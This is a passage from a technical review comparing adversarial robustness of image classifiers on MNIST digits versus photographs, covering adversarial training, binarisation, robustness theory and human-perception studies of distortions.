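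The second data set, the Bernoulli model, imitates MNIST's near-binary pixels. Every pixel is either +1 or −1, and the two classes have exactly opposite patterns. A pixel matches its class's pattern only slightly more than half the time. As with the first data set, one training image is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more for robustness.

Rounding each pixel to the nearer of its two values removes the difference, because it undoes every distortion smaller than 1. One training image is then enough for robustness too. Rounding doesn't help in the Gaussian model, where a pixel can take any value.

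To test the theory on real images, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, the networks needed considerably more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

They then replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters, which keep only the part of a pixel's value above ε and the part of its darkness above ε:

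max(0, x − ε) and max(0, 1 − x − ε).

Brightening a black pixel by up to ε doesn't change the first output, and darkening a white pixel by up to ε doesn't change the second. With these filters, the network needed far fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, normal training with the filters came close to the best robustness then known for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the filters made no significant difference.

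The experiment links the sample-size explanation to MNIST's pixels. MNIST doesn't have many more images than CIFAR-10, but its pixels are nearly binary, so a network can use a simple rule and needs fewer images to become robust. Like Ding and colleagues' results, the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary MNIST networks.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* tested how sample size affects the robustness of normally trained networks by adding computer-generated images to the training sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the number of images grew, robustness first fell and then rose. The rise began earliest for MNIST and latest for CIFAR-10, as one would expect if MNIST's training set is large relative to the difficulty of its task.

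The later rise in robustness may be partly an artefact. With more data, the networks became so confident that their gradients almost vanished, which can make a gradient-based attack fail even when an adversarial example is close by. The paper treats the improvement as real because the networks contained nothing designed to hide gradients. Robustness to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which depends less on the network's confidence, also improved, but only with more data. An attack that uses no gradients would be a better check of whether the improvement is real.

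### Limits set by the images

Even unlimited training data might not help if the images made errors unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues' argument about evenly spread images predicts such a limit on robustness, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) developed a way to estimate it from real images.

Suppose a classifier mislabels the images in a region that contains 1% of all images. An attacker can fool it on any image within ε of that region. If images are highly concentrated, in the mathematical sense, every region that contains 1% of them is close to nearly all the others, so no classifier with 1% error can be robust. If some region with 1% of the images is close to few others, a classifier could be robust if all its errors fell there.

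Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for such regions. For L-infinity distance, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then expanded the region by ε and counted the test images inside it. To compare the result with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, they chose regions with about the same error on unattacked images:

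| Data set and budget | Error under attack, estimated best | Error under attack, trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.2% | 53.0% |

They concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit, while concentration couldn't explain the poor result on CIFAR-10. But the search finds only one good region, and a better one may exist, so the MNIST network may have been further from the limit than it appears in the table. Under L2 there was clearly room to improve on MNIST, since at a distance of 1.5 the estimated best error was 2.1%, compared with 20% for one of the most robust networks of the time.

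*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) later found better regions by using ones with a single flat edge. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a starting error of about 5%, the estimate of the lowest achievable error under attack fell from 18.1% to 6.3%. The paper concluded that concentration isn't an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these image sets.

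These estimates assume that a small distortion never changes an image's true label, and they allow the errors to fall anywhere. Real networks tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricted the errors accordingly for CIFAR-10 and found that the limits on robustness were consistently lower. Some of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from images that are hard to label. Even if a classifier's errors could satisfy every condition in theory, no practical training method might be able to produce that classifier.

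### How large a robust network must be

A robust network may also need more parameters for photographs than for digits. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on how smooth a function can be if it fits n noisy training labels with p parameters. Let L be the greatest rate at which the function's output changes per unit of L2 distance. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

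L ≥ √(nd/p).

With about as many parameters as images, L must be at least √d, so some small change to an input can alter the output sharply. Keeping L constant as images grow takes about nd parameters. The proof combines two estimates:

1. On images that satisfy isoperimetry, a function with a small L is almost constant over most of the data. The chance that one such function fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
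2. A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

Besides isoperimetry, the theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the function fits them with error below the noise level, and that the parameters aren't extremely large.

Bubeck and Sellke applied their law of robustness to real images in what they called a "highly speculative" discussion. They replaced the pixel count with an effective dimension, similar to the images' intrinsic dimension. For MNIST, an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives an estimate of about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters for a robust model. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is too high for the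 jump but consistent with the model that reached 95%.

For ImageNet, they assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count. Under these assumptions, a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust ImageNet networks might not exist yet because the networks were too small.

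That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed number of images and effective dimension. The contest version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, which lowers the estimated number of parameters required roughly tenfold. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, compared with the roughly 2,000 they used. At 40, even 14 million images would require only about 600 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. They cautioned that such estimates may not measure the dimension relevant to their theorem, so the real requirement could be anywhere in this range.

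The theorem also concerns L2 smoothness and fit to the training data, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images under L-infinity attacks. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to the number of images may be enough. It cites networks that fit their training images robustly with about 10⁶ parameters for CIFAR-10 and about 10⁷ to 10⁸ for ImageNet.

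Network size is a less likely explanation for the gap between ordinary networks. A network with enough parameters can represent a smooth function, but normal training doesn't necessarily produce one. Among the ImageNet networks that Su and colleagues tested, architecture affected robustness more than size did.

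## Defence experiments on digits and photographs

Tabacof and Valle compared undefended networks. Defences have also worked much better on digits than on photographs. Training can make an MNIST network withstand large changes to every pixel with almost no loss of accuracy, and simply rounding the pixels gives much of the same protection. Neither method works as well on photographs. But the protection on MNIST depends heavily on how the attacker is allowed to spread the distortion over the image.

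### Adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ of error(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every pixel change in δ at most ε.

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training image and y is its label. PGD handles the inner maximization by searching for the distortion δ that raises the error most. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that distorted image, and PGD repeats the search on the updated network.

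They used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of their larger networks on test images:

| Training and attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training, no attack | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Normal training, FGSM | 6.4% | 32.7% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
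| Adversarial training, strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-10, although the perturbations allowed on MNIST were almost ten times as large. The strongest PGD attack on the MNIST network was also more thorough, taking 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, while the CIFAR-10 attack took 20 steps from one.

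Both results have held up well against later L-infinity attacks. A 2018 attack lowered the MNIST figure only to 88.79%. For CIFAR-10, the RobustBench leaderboard lists 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which works without gradients.

The attack used in training strongly affects how robust a network becomes. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it learned to cope with only one narrow type of distortion, and was 95.1% accurate under FGSM but 0.0% accurate under PGD.

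### Thresholds in the first layer

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was small enough for them to inspect its weights. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, it used only three, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. A filter normally combines neighbouring pixels, but these three treated every pixel separately and computed

max(0, αx − β)

for some constants α and β. The output is zero until the pixel value x passes a threshold, β/α, so brightening a black pixel slightly has no effect, as with Schmidt and colleagues' hand-built filters.

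Adversarial training produced these thresholds without anyone building them in, and they appeared in both of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way from different random weights. This is direct evidence that the networks relied on MNIST's near-binary pixels, which Ding and colleagues' results on altered data sets also suggest.

The thresholds alone may not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into networks by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image. Schmidt and colleagues had more success with normal training, but they used a budget of 0.1 and filters that protected white pixels as well as black ones. Mądry and colleagues give no details of their attempt, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

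### Rounding every pixel to black or white

A simpler way to use near-binary pixels is binarisation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, worked out what it does to an attack with a budget of 0.3. Suppose that the classifier rounds every pixel at 0.5 before looking at the image:

- An attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3. It rounds back to 0.
- An attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7. It rounds back to 1.
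- An attacker lowers a grey pixel from 0.6 to 0.3. It would have rounded to 1, but now it rounds to 0.

Only pixels with values between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross 0.5. In an average MNIST image, 6% of the pixels are in this range, and more than 80% are exactly black or white. After rounding, the attacked digit therefore differs from the original in at most 6% of its pixels, or about 47 of the 784.

Tramèr and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary convolutional network without adversarial training. Under an iterative FGSM attack with full access to the network, its accuracy was at least 88.6%, close to the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

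Rounding probably protects the digit more by restricting which pixels an attacker can flip than by keeping their number small. The small number can't be the whole reason, because in a later experiment changing a median of 11 pixels was enough to fool a binarised network when the attacker could choose any pixels. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip up to 47, but only those that were originally grey. These are mostly at the edges of strokes, so flipping them makes a stroke slightly thicker or thinner and can't add a new one.

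### Rounding photographs

Tramèr and colleagues knew of no similarly simple procedure for ImageNet. A photograph has pixels of every brightness, so rounding them all to black or white destroys much of the picture. Rounding to more levels preserves the picture but creates more thresholds that an attacker can push pixels across.

If pixel values are evenly spread and rounded to levels a distance s apart, an attacker with budget ε can push a fraction of about 2ε/s of them to a different level. With 16 levels, s is 1/15, or 0.067, so at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 the attacker can change the level of about 47% of the values. Each of these then moves by 0.067, more than four times the attacker's original change of 0.016. Rounding can therefore make the distortion larger when the attacker takes it into account.

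Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured how rounding pixel values affects attacks that don't take the rounding into account. They rounded MNIST digits to one bit per pixel (binarisation) and ImageNet photographs to four bits per colour value (16 levels). They made the adversarial images for ordinary networks, using 100 starting images per data set, and compared accuracy before and after rounding. In the targeted attacks below, the target is the next label in the list of classes.

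| Attack | MNIST, before → after | ImageNet, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.43% → 99.33% | 69.7% → 68.0% |
| FGSM | 54% → 92% | 1% → 5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 9% → 87% | 0% → 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0% → 100% | 0% → 66% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% → 83% | 10% → 84% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 38% |

Under iterative FGSM, rounding restored most of the MNIST labels but almost none of the ImageNet labels, even though the MNIST distortions were about 75 times as large. Their average L-infinity distance was 0.302, compared with 0.004 for ImageNet.

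Rounding did better on photographs against the Carlini-Wagner attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that their methods did poorly against FGSM and its iterative version because those attacks make larger distortions. Their ImageNet figures don't fit this explanation well. When the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack targeted the least likely label, its distortions were larger than those of iterative FGSM in both L-infinity and L2 distance, yet rounding restored 79% of the labels. The network's confidence is a more plausible explanation. The network gave the wrong label an average probability of 99.7% after iterative FGSM and 81% after the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the iterative FGSM images were probably further past the decision boundary.

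None of these figures measures protection against an informed attacker. Xu and colleagues pointed out that someone who knows about the binarisation can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look plain grey to a person, but binarisation would turn it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker wanted.

For this reason, they proposed rounding as part of a detector, which flags an image if the network's output changes too much when the image is rounded or smoothed. They tested the detector against an attack designed to evade it. The untargeted version succeeded on 68% of the digits with no limit on the distortion, but on only 1% when the distortion was limited to 0.3. They ran this test only on MNIST, so the ImageNet results are at best an optimistic estimate of what rounding can do.

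### The same network under other measures

An L-infinity budget limits the change in each pixel, so thresholding or rounding can undo it. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested whether this protection extends to L2 and L0 perturbations. They attacked six MNIST classifiers with many methods and kept the smallest successful distortion for each digit.

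Two of the classifiers were their own, ABS and Binary ABS. The others were an ordinary convolutional network, a similar network with binarised inputs, Mądry and colleagues' published network, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Each entry below gives the median distortion, followed by the accuracy at a fixed budget:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L-infinity (budget 0.3) | L2 (budget 1.5) | L0 (budget 12 pixels) |
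| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Binarised network | 98.5% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 0.19 / 22% | 1.5 / 53% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 / 8% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

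Adversarial training raised the median L-infinity distortion from 0.08 to 0.34, but the median L2 distortion only from 1.1 to 1.4. The adversarially trained network was the easiest to fool by L0, since changing four pixels was enough for the typical digit, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

The thresholds may explain why the network resists a distortion spread thinly over many pixels but fails against one with a much smaller L2 length concentrated in a few. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a distortion with an L2 length of 8.4, but the thresholds block most of it. Changing eight pixels by 0.5 produces an L2 length of only 1.4, but all eight changes can get through.

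Schott and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does "not much better than simple input binarization". In support of this, the median L-infinity distortion was 0.34 for both the adversarially trained network and the binarised one. However, against perturbations of up to 0.3, the adversarially trained network was 88% accurate and the binarised one 64%. Tramèr and colleagues had reported 88.6% for binarisation. They used a different network and far fewer attacks, so binarisation alone is probably weaker than their result suggested.

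The binarised network also had a lower median L2 distortion than the ordinary one, 0.9 against 1.1. Rounding can magnify a small change, because a pixel at 0.45 becomes fully white if it rises by only 0.05. Rounding at the input therefore can't be why ordinary MNIST networks withstand more L2 distortion than CIFAR-10 networks. The protection from rounding is specific to L-infinity, though near-binary pixels might still help in some other way.

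Distortions that none of these measures describes well can also defeat the defended networks. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running iterative FGSM. Their binarised network and Mądry and colleagues' network both classified more than 95% of the rotated digits correctly without the attack, but only 65% with it. Flipping five random pixels per digit as well reduced both networks' accuracy to below 50%.

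### Classifying by reconstruction

Schott and colleagues designed ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", to depend less on one measure. An ordinary network learns to separate the ten digits from one another. ABS learns what each digit looks like and labels an image by asking which digit could best have produced it:

1. Train a separate generative network for each digit, using only images of that digit. Each network G_c turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of digit c.
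2. For a new image x, search each network for the z whose picture matches x most closely. ABS tries 8,000 random starting points and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Give each digit the score

   score of c = −‖x − G_c(z)‖² / (2σ²) − penalty for an unusual z,

   where σ is a constant that sets how much mismatch counts.
4. Choose the digit with the highest score.

Binary ABS also rounds the pixels to black or white before the search, and it multiplies each digit's score by a learned factor close to 1.

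The score can't change abruptly, because a distortion with an L2 length of 0.5 changes the distance between the image and any reconstruction by at most 0.5. Schott and colleagues used this to calculate the L2 length below which a distortion should not change the label, provided that the search in step 2 finds the best match. This length averaged 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS.

Attacks needed a median L2 distortion of 2.3 to fool ABS, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network. The claim that ABS is harder to fool depends on these attacks, because the safe distance of 0.69 is below 1.1 and so isn't enough to show it. ABS was also much harder to fool by L0, but it was weak against L-infinity attacks, with only 8% accuracy at a budget of 0.3.

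Binary ABS did much better by L-infinity, but its L2 distortion fell to 1.3. Neither version was best by all three measures. Still, the ABS results show that an MNIST classifier can withstand about twice as much L2 distortion as an ordinary network and lose almost no clean accuracy.

The method doesn't carry over easily to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled only 54% of unattacked images correctly. It also needs one generative network per class and a separate search through each, so ImageNet would require a thousand searches per photograph. Schott and colleagues thought better generative networks might help.

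### Attacks that lack useful gradients

Some of the robustness measured on MNIST has come from attacks that failed to find adversarial examples close to the original digit. Most attacks follow the network's gradient, which is how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the error. Rounding makes this gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded value. A threshold has the same effect on every pixel below it, which on MNIST includes most of the image.

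This probably explains a large disagreement about Mądry and colleagues' network. In their tests with PGD, it was still quite accurate at an L2 distance of 4.5, and the median distortion needed to fool it was above 5. Schott and colleagues found a median of 4.8 with a similar gradient attack but only 1.4 with the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's final labels, starting from an image with the wrong label and moving it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Gradient attacks alone would have made the network appear more than three times as robust by L2 as it was.

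No single attack was best on every classifier. On the binarised network, the Boundary Attack needed a median L2 distortion of 3.3, while DeepFool needed about 1.0. DeepFool uses the gradient, which the rounding step removes, so Schott and colleagues had to replace it. One method was to calculate the gradient as if rounding left each pixel unchanged. Another was to alter the input slightly and measure how the output changed.

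ABS has a similar problem, because its search through possible reconstructions stops attackers from calculating gradients directly. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage, so they used estimated gradients, attacks that need only labels, and a new attack that moves the image towards the best reconstruction of a different digit. The new attack reached a median L2 distortion of 2.7, and the best attack for each digit gave 2.3. Both values are upper bounds on the median distortion needed to fool ABS.

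Failed gradients, however, don't explain the difference Tabacof and Valle noticed. On Schott and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, the main L-infinity attacks agreed closely, with median perturbations between 0.08 and 0.10. In L2, the medians for DeepFool, the iterative gradient attack and the Boundary Attack were all between 1.1 and 1.2. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks on Inception v3 needed average perturbations of 0.004 in L-infinity and 0.32 in L2. Even with a broad set of attacks, the ordinary MNIST network withstood about 20 times as much distortion as Inception v3 in L-infinity and three times as much in L2.

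### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Early attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet also suffered from misleading gradients. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network with one-step attacks to save computing time. The network resisted other one-step attacks but remained vulnerable to iterative ones.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the training had made the gradients less informative without removing the adversarial examples. They attacked the network with one-step distortions of 16/256. Distortions calculated from its own gradients caused 26.6% error, while those calculated from a different, undefended network caused 36.3%, so an attacker could do more damage without using the defended network's weights.

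Later researchers trained ImageNet networks with several PGD steps, usually at a budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four of these networks on a random sample of 1,000 test photographs. All four were trained with three PGD steps per image.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
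| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Accuracy was only 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so there is little sign here of the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that AutoAttack had improved on almost all the original evaluations of defences in a large comparison. AutoAttack is therefore a better basis than PGD alone for comparing networks from different research groups.

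These four are among the stronger defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of all 30 ImageNet networks that RobustBench listed at 4/255, none published later than 2024. Their average accuracy was 73.1% on clean photographs and 46.7% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of undefended networks with the same architecture. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, even though it was trained against perturbations up to 19 times as large.

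### Accuracies at different budgets

The robust accuracies below don't form a ranking, because the customary perturbation budgets differ between data sets. The last column gives robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, because the networks differ in how many images they label correctly without an attack.

| Network | Budget | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
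| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | PGD | 98.8% | 89.3% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.031 | AutoAttack | 87.1% | 44.0% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust in Bunzel's survey | 0.031 | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.3% | 80% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 0.016 | AutoAttack | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |

Swin-L has a higher robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but it was tested at half the perturbation budget. At the CIFAR-10 network's budget of 0.031, Swin-L's accuracy could be above or below 44%.

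Accuracy can also collapse just beyond the budget used in training. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 93.71% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 and 0.02% at 0.4. Xu and colleagues measured 14.84% at 0.4, perhaps with a weaker version of the attack. At 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network was 11 percentage points more accurate than Binary ABS, but Schott and colleagues found that a budget of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS.

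The collapse seems to come from the training rather than the digits. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the network with PGD at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, but this didn't succeed above 0.3. Above 0.5, failure is unavoidable because an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues note. Between 0.3 and 0.5, a black pixel is still darker than a white one after the attack, and Binary ABS withstood a median perturbation of 0.44. In Xu and colleagues' test, adding binarisation to the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy at 0.4 to 94.21%, although the attacker didn't know about the binarisation.

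Accuracies measured at different budgets can be soundly compared only when the more accurate network also faced the larger budget. A larger budget can only help an attacker, so Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network must be at least as accurate at 0.016 as at 0.3, provided that the attack at 0.3 came close to the best possible. The MNIST network is therefore more robust than Swin-L at both L-infinity budgets, but the two figures aren't enough to tell by how much.

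The same reasoning applies to an undefended MNIST network. The larger of Yang and colleagues' normally trained MNIST networks was 86.0% accurate at a budget of 0.1, while the adversarially trained Swin-L was 62.3% accurate at less than a sixth of that budget.

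## When people see a distortion and when it changes the label

Tabacof and Valle called the distortions on MNIST "more visible" based on their own impression of the distortions displayed alone, and they didn't test viewers. Other researchers have tested how easily people notice a distortion in the altered image. A person can notice a change and still read the same digit, so these studies don't establish what label people would give.

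### Why plain backgrounds reveal small changes

Busy detail in a picture makes small changes nearby harder to see, an effect that vision researchers call contrast masking. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it by changing ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount in two places. The changes were hard to find on an untidy desk but noticeable on a black bag.

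They expressed the effect as a formula:

sensitivity of a pixel = 1 / (standard deviation of the pixel values in a small block around it).

This method measures a whole distortion by multiplying each pixel's change by its sensitivity and adding up the results. A change of 0.05 counts as 0.25 in a textured area with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a nearly plain area with a standard deviation of 0.01, it counts as 5, or 20 times as much.

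The L2 and L-infinity distances are the same for these two changes. Both depend on how much the pixels change, not on where, so randomly shuffling a distortion's values among the pixels would not change either distance.

Most of an MNIST image is uniformly black, so the standard deviation there is zero and the formula gives infinite sensitivity. That can't be right, since nobody can see an arbitrarily small change, but the formula does indicate that an attacker can hide changes at the edges of strokes and not in the background. A photograph usually has texture in many places, so the same change in pixel values is generally easier to see on a digit.

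### Distortions that follow the picture

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack that takes advantage of masking. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack adjusts every pixel separately and can leave specks on a plain background. Their version works as follows:

1. Link neighbouring pixels, strongly if they have similar colours in the original image and weakly if an edge separates them.
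2. At every step of the attack, smooth the distortion along these links.
3. Adjust the smoothed distortion to make it shorter while still fooling the network.

The resulting distortion varies gradually over plain areas, but it can be noisy in textured areas and change abruptly at edges. In one ImageNet example, it had a larger L2 norm than the ordinary attack's distortion, yet Zhang and colleagues judged it totally invisible, even after they processed the image to exaggerate local differences in brightness.

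That is a single photograph, and they tested no independent viewers. Across 1,000 photographs, the smooth distortions were shorter on average than the ordinary attack's (3.00 versus 4.91 on Inception v3). Smoothing restricts the attacker, so it can't reduce the length of the shortest distortion that changes the label. The ordinary attack must therefore have found distortions much longer than necessary, and a version of PGD without smoothing did reach an average of 1.80.

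A fairer estimate of the cost of smoothness compares the best average with smoothing to the best without it:

| Network | Best L2 without smoothing | Best L2 with smoothing | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.71 | 1.97 | 15% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 17% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.63 | 4.80 | 32% |

The smooth attacks on ImageNet failed on 4% and 7% of the photographs, and the averages exclude those failures. Even so, following the picture's structure added no more distortion on digits than on photographs. But simply smoothing each PGD step nearly doubled the distortion on MNIST, to 3.36. Zhang and colleagues explained that smoothing over large flat areas destroys much of the pattern that the attack needs.

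### Testing distance measures on viewers

L2 and L-infinity belong to a family of distances called Lp. The Lp distance between two images is the p-th root of the sum of the sizes of the pixel changes, each raised to the power p. L2 has p = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p goes to infinity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found 27 highly cited papers that measured attacks with Lp distances. Half of them did so because other papers had.

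Sen and colleagues tested the whole family on three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen a distortion until they could just see a difference, and they could go back to the original at any time. They worked on their own computers or tablets, so screens and lighting varied.

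One comparison rules out every Lp distance as a threshold of visibility. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or around the eyes. If both versions change each value by the same amount, their Lp distances are equal for every p. But the median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps out of 255 and the changes around the eyes at 37. The best approximation was p = 3, but it still left considerable variation.

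The type of distortion also mattered. On the macaw, the median participant noticed a PGD distortion at an L2 length of about 4.1, on the 0-to-1 scale. When every pixel value moved by the same amount towards mid-grey, the median participant noticed at about 17. Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of 0.96 to make the same kind of network give a randomly chosen wrong label. An attack could therefore probably fool the network on this photograph with a distortion much smaller than people would notice.

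Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested 18 people in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The participants sat about seven picture heights from a 27-inch monitor. They saw each original ImageNet photograph beside an altered version and rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The study used 12 photographs and 360 altered versions, made with six attacks on Inception v3. The FGSM budgets ranged from 0.002 to 0.4, but Fezza and colleagues don't state the pixel scale.

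They concluded that Lp distances are unsuitable for judging visibility. Their results support this for L-infinity, which had a rank correlation of 0.645 with the ratings, but not for L2, which had 0.958. Of the 15 alternative measures they tested, only one had a higher correlation than L2, at 0.973. Another had the same correlation as L2 because, for images of equal size, it is the L2 length on a different scale.

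The two experiments are compatible. Fezza and colleagues' distortions ranged from invisible to glaring, and L2 can rank such a range well even if it doesn't predict exactly when people will notice a particular pattern. But neither experiment included digits, so L2's ability to rank distortions of photographs doesn't mean that distortions of equal L2 length are equally visible on MNIST and ImageNet.

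Other comparisons of distance measures with human perception also gave mixed results. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people chose the altered images most like an original photograph or road sign. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by L1, the sum of the absolute changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a closer match using a distance calculated from AlexNet's internal responses, which had a correlation of 0.94 with human perception across several types of attack.

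However, a network's internal responses aren't always a good guide to what people notice. When Sen and colleagues measured distance in Inception v3's last hidden layer, the just-noticeable PGD distortion of the macaw had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red pixels. This gap is unsurprising because the PGD attack targeted that same network.

### How well people read attacked digits

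In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues asked 349 people online to read MNIST digits. Their attack picks the pixels that most raise the target label's score and turns them fully white. It succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

Participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. When the attack had changed fewer than 112 pixels (14.29% of the image), they named 90% correctly, but above that level they named only 71% correctly. The typical attack therefore changed far fewer pixels than it took to make people misread many of the digits.

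Papernot and colleagues also varied how much they changed each chosen pixel. People read the digits about as well as unaltered ones when the change was at most 0.7 in either direction. At the full change of 1, their accuracy fell to about 90%.

Papernot and colleagues asked people which digit they saw, but not whether anything looked wrong, so the answers don't support their conclusion that people could not perceive the distortions. A white speck on a black background can be obvious without making a 3 look like a 5.

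### Digits that people read differently

Papernot and colleagues chose the pixels in their experiment to fool a network. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, instead looked for small changes that would make people read a different digit. A network that keeps the old label after such a change is wrong, and Tramèr and colleagues call the changed image an invariance-based adversarial example.

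Their attack doesn't use a network at all:

1. Take a test digit and search the training set for images of other digits.
2. Shift and rotate those images slightly, which doesn't change what they represent, and choose the one closest to the test digit.
3. Move the test digit towards the chosen image within the budget. For L0, divide the differing pixels into clusters and try changing only some of the clusters.

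The researchers made 100 altered digits for L0 and 100 for each of two L-infinity budgets, 0.3 and 0.4. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then read 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the readers agreed on a new label.

| Change | Digits that people read differently |
| --- | --- |
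| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
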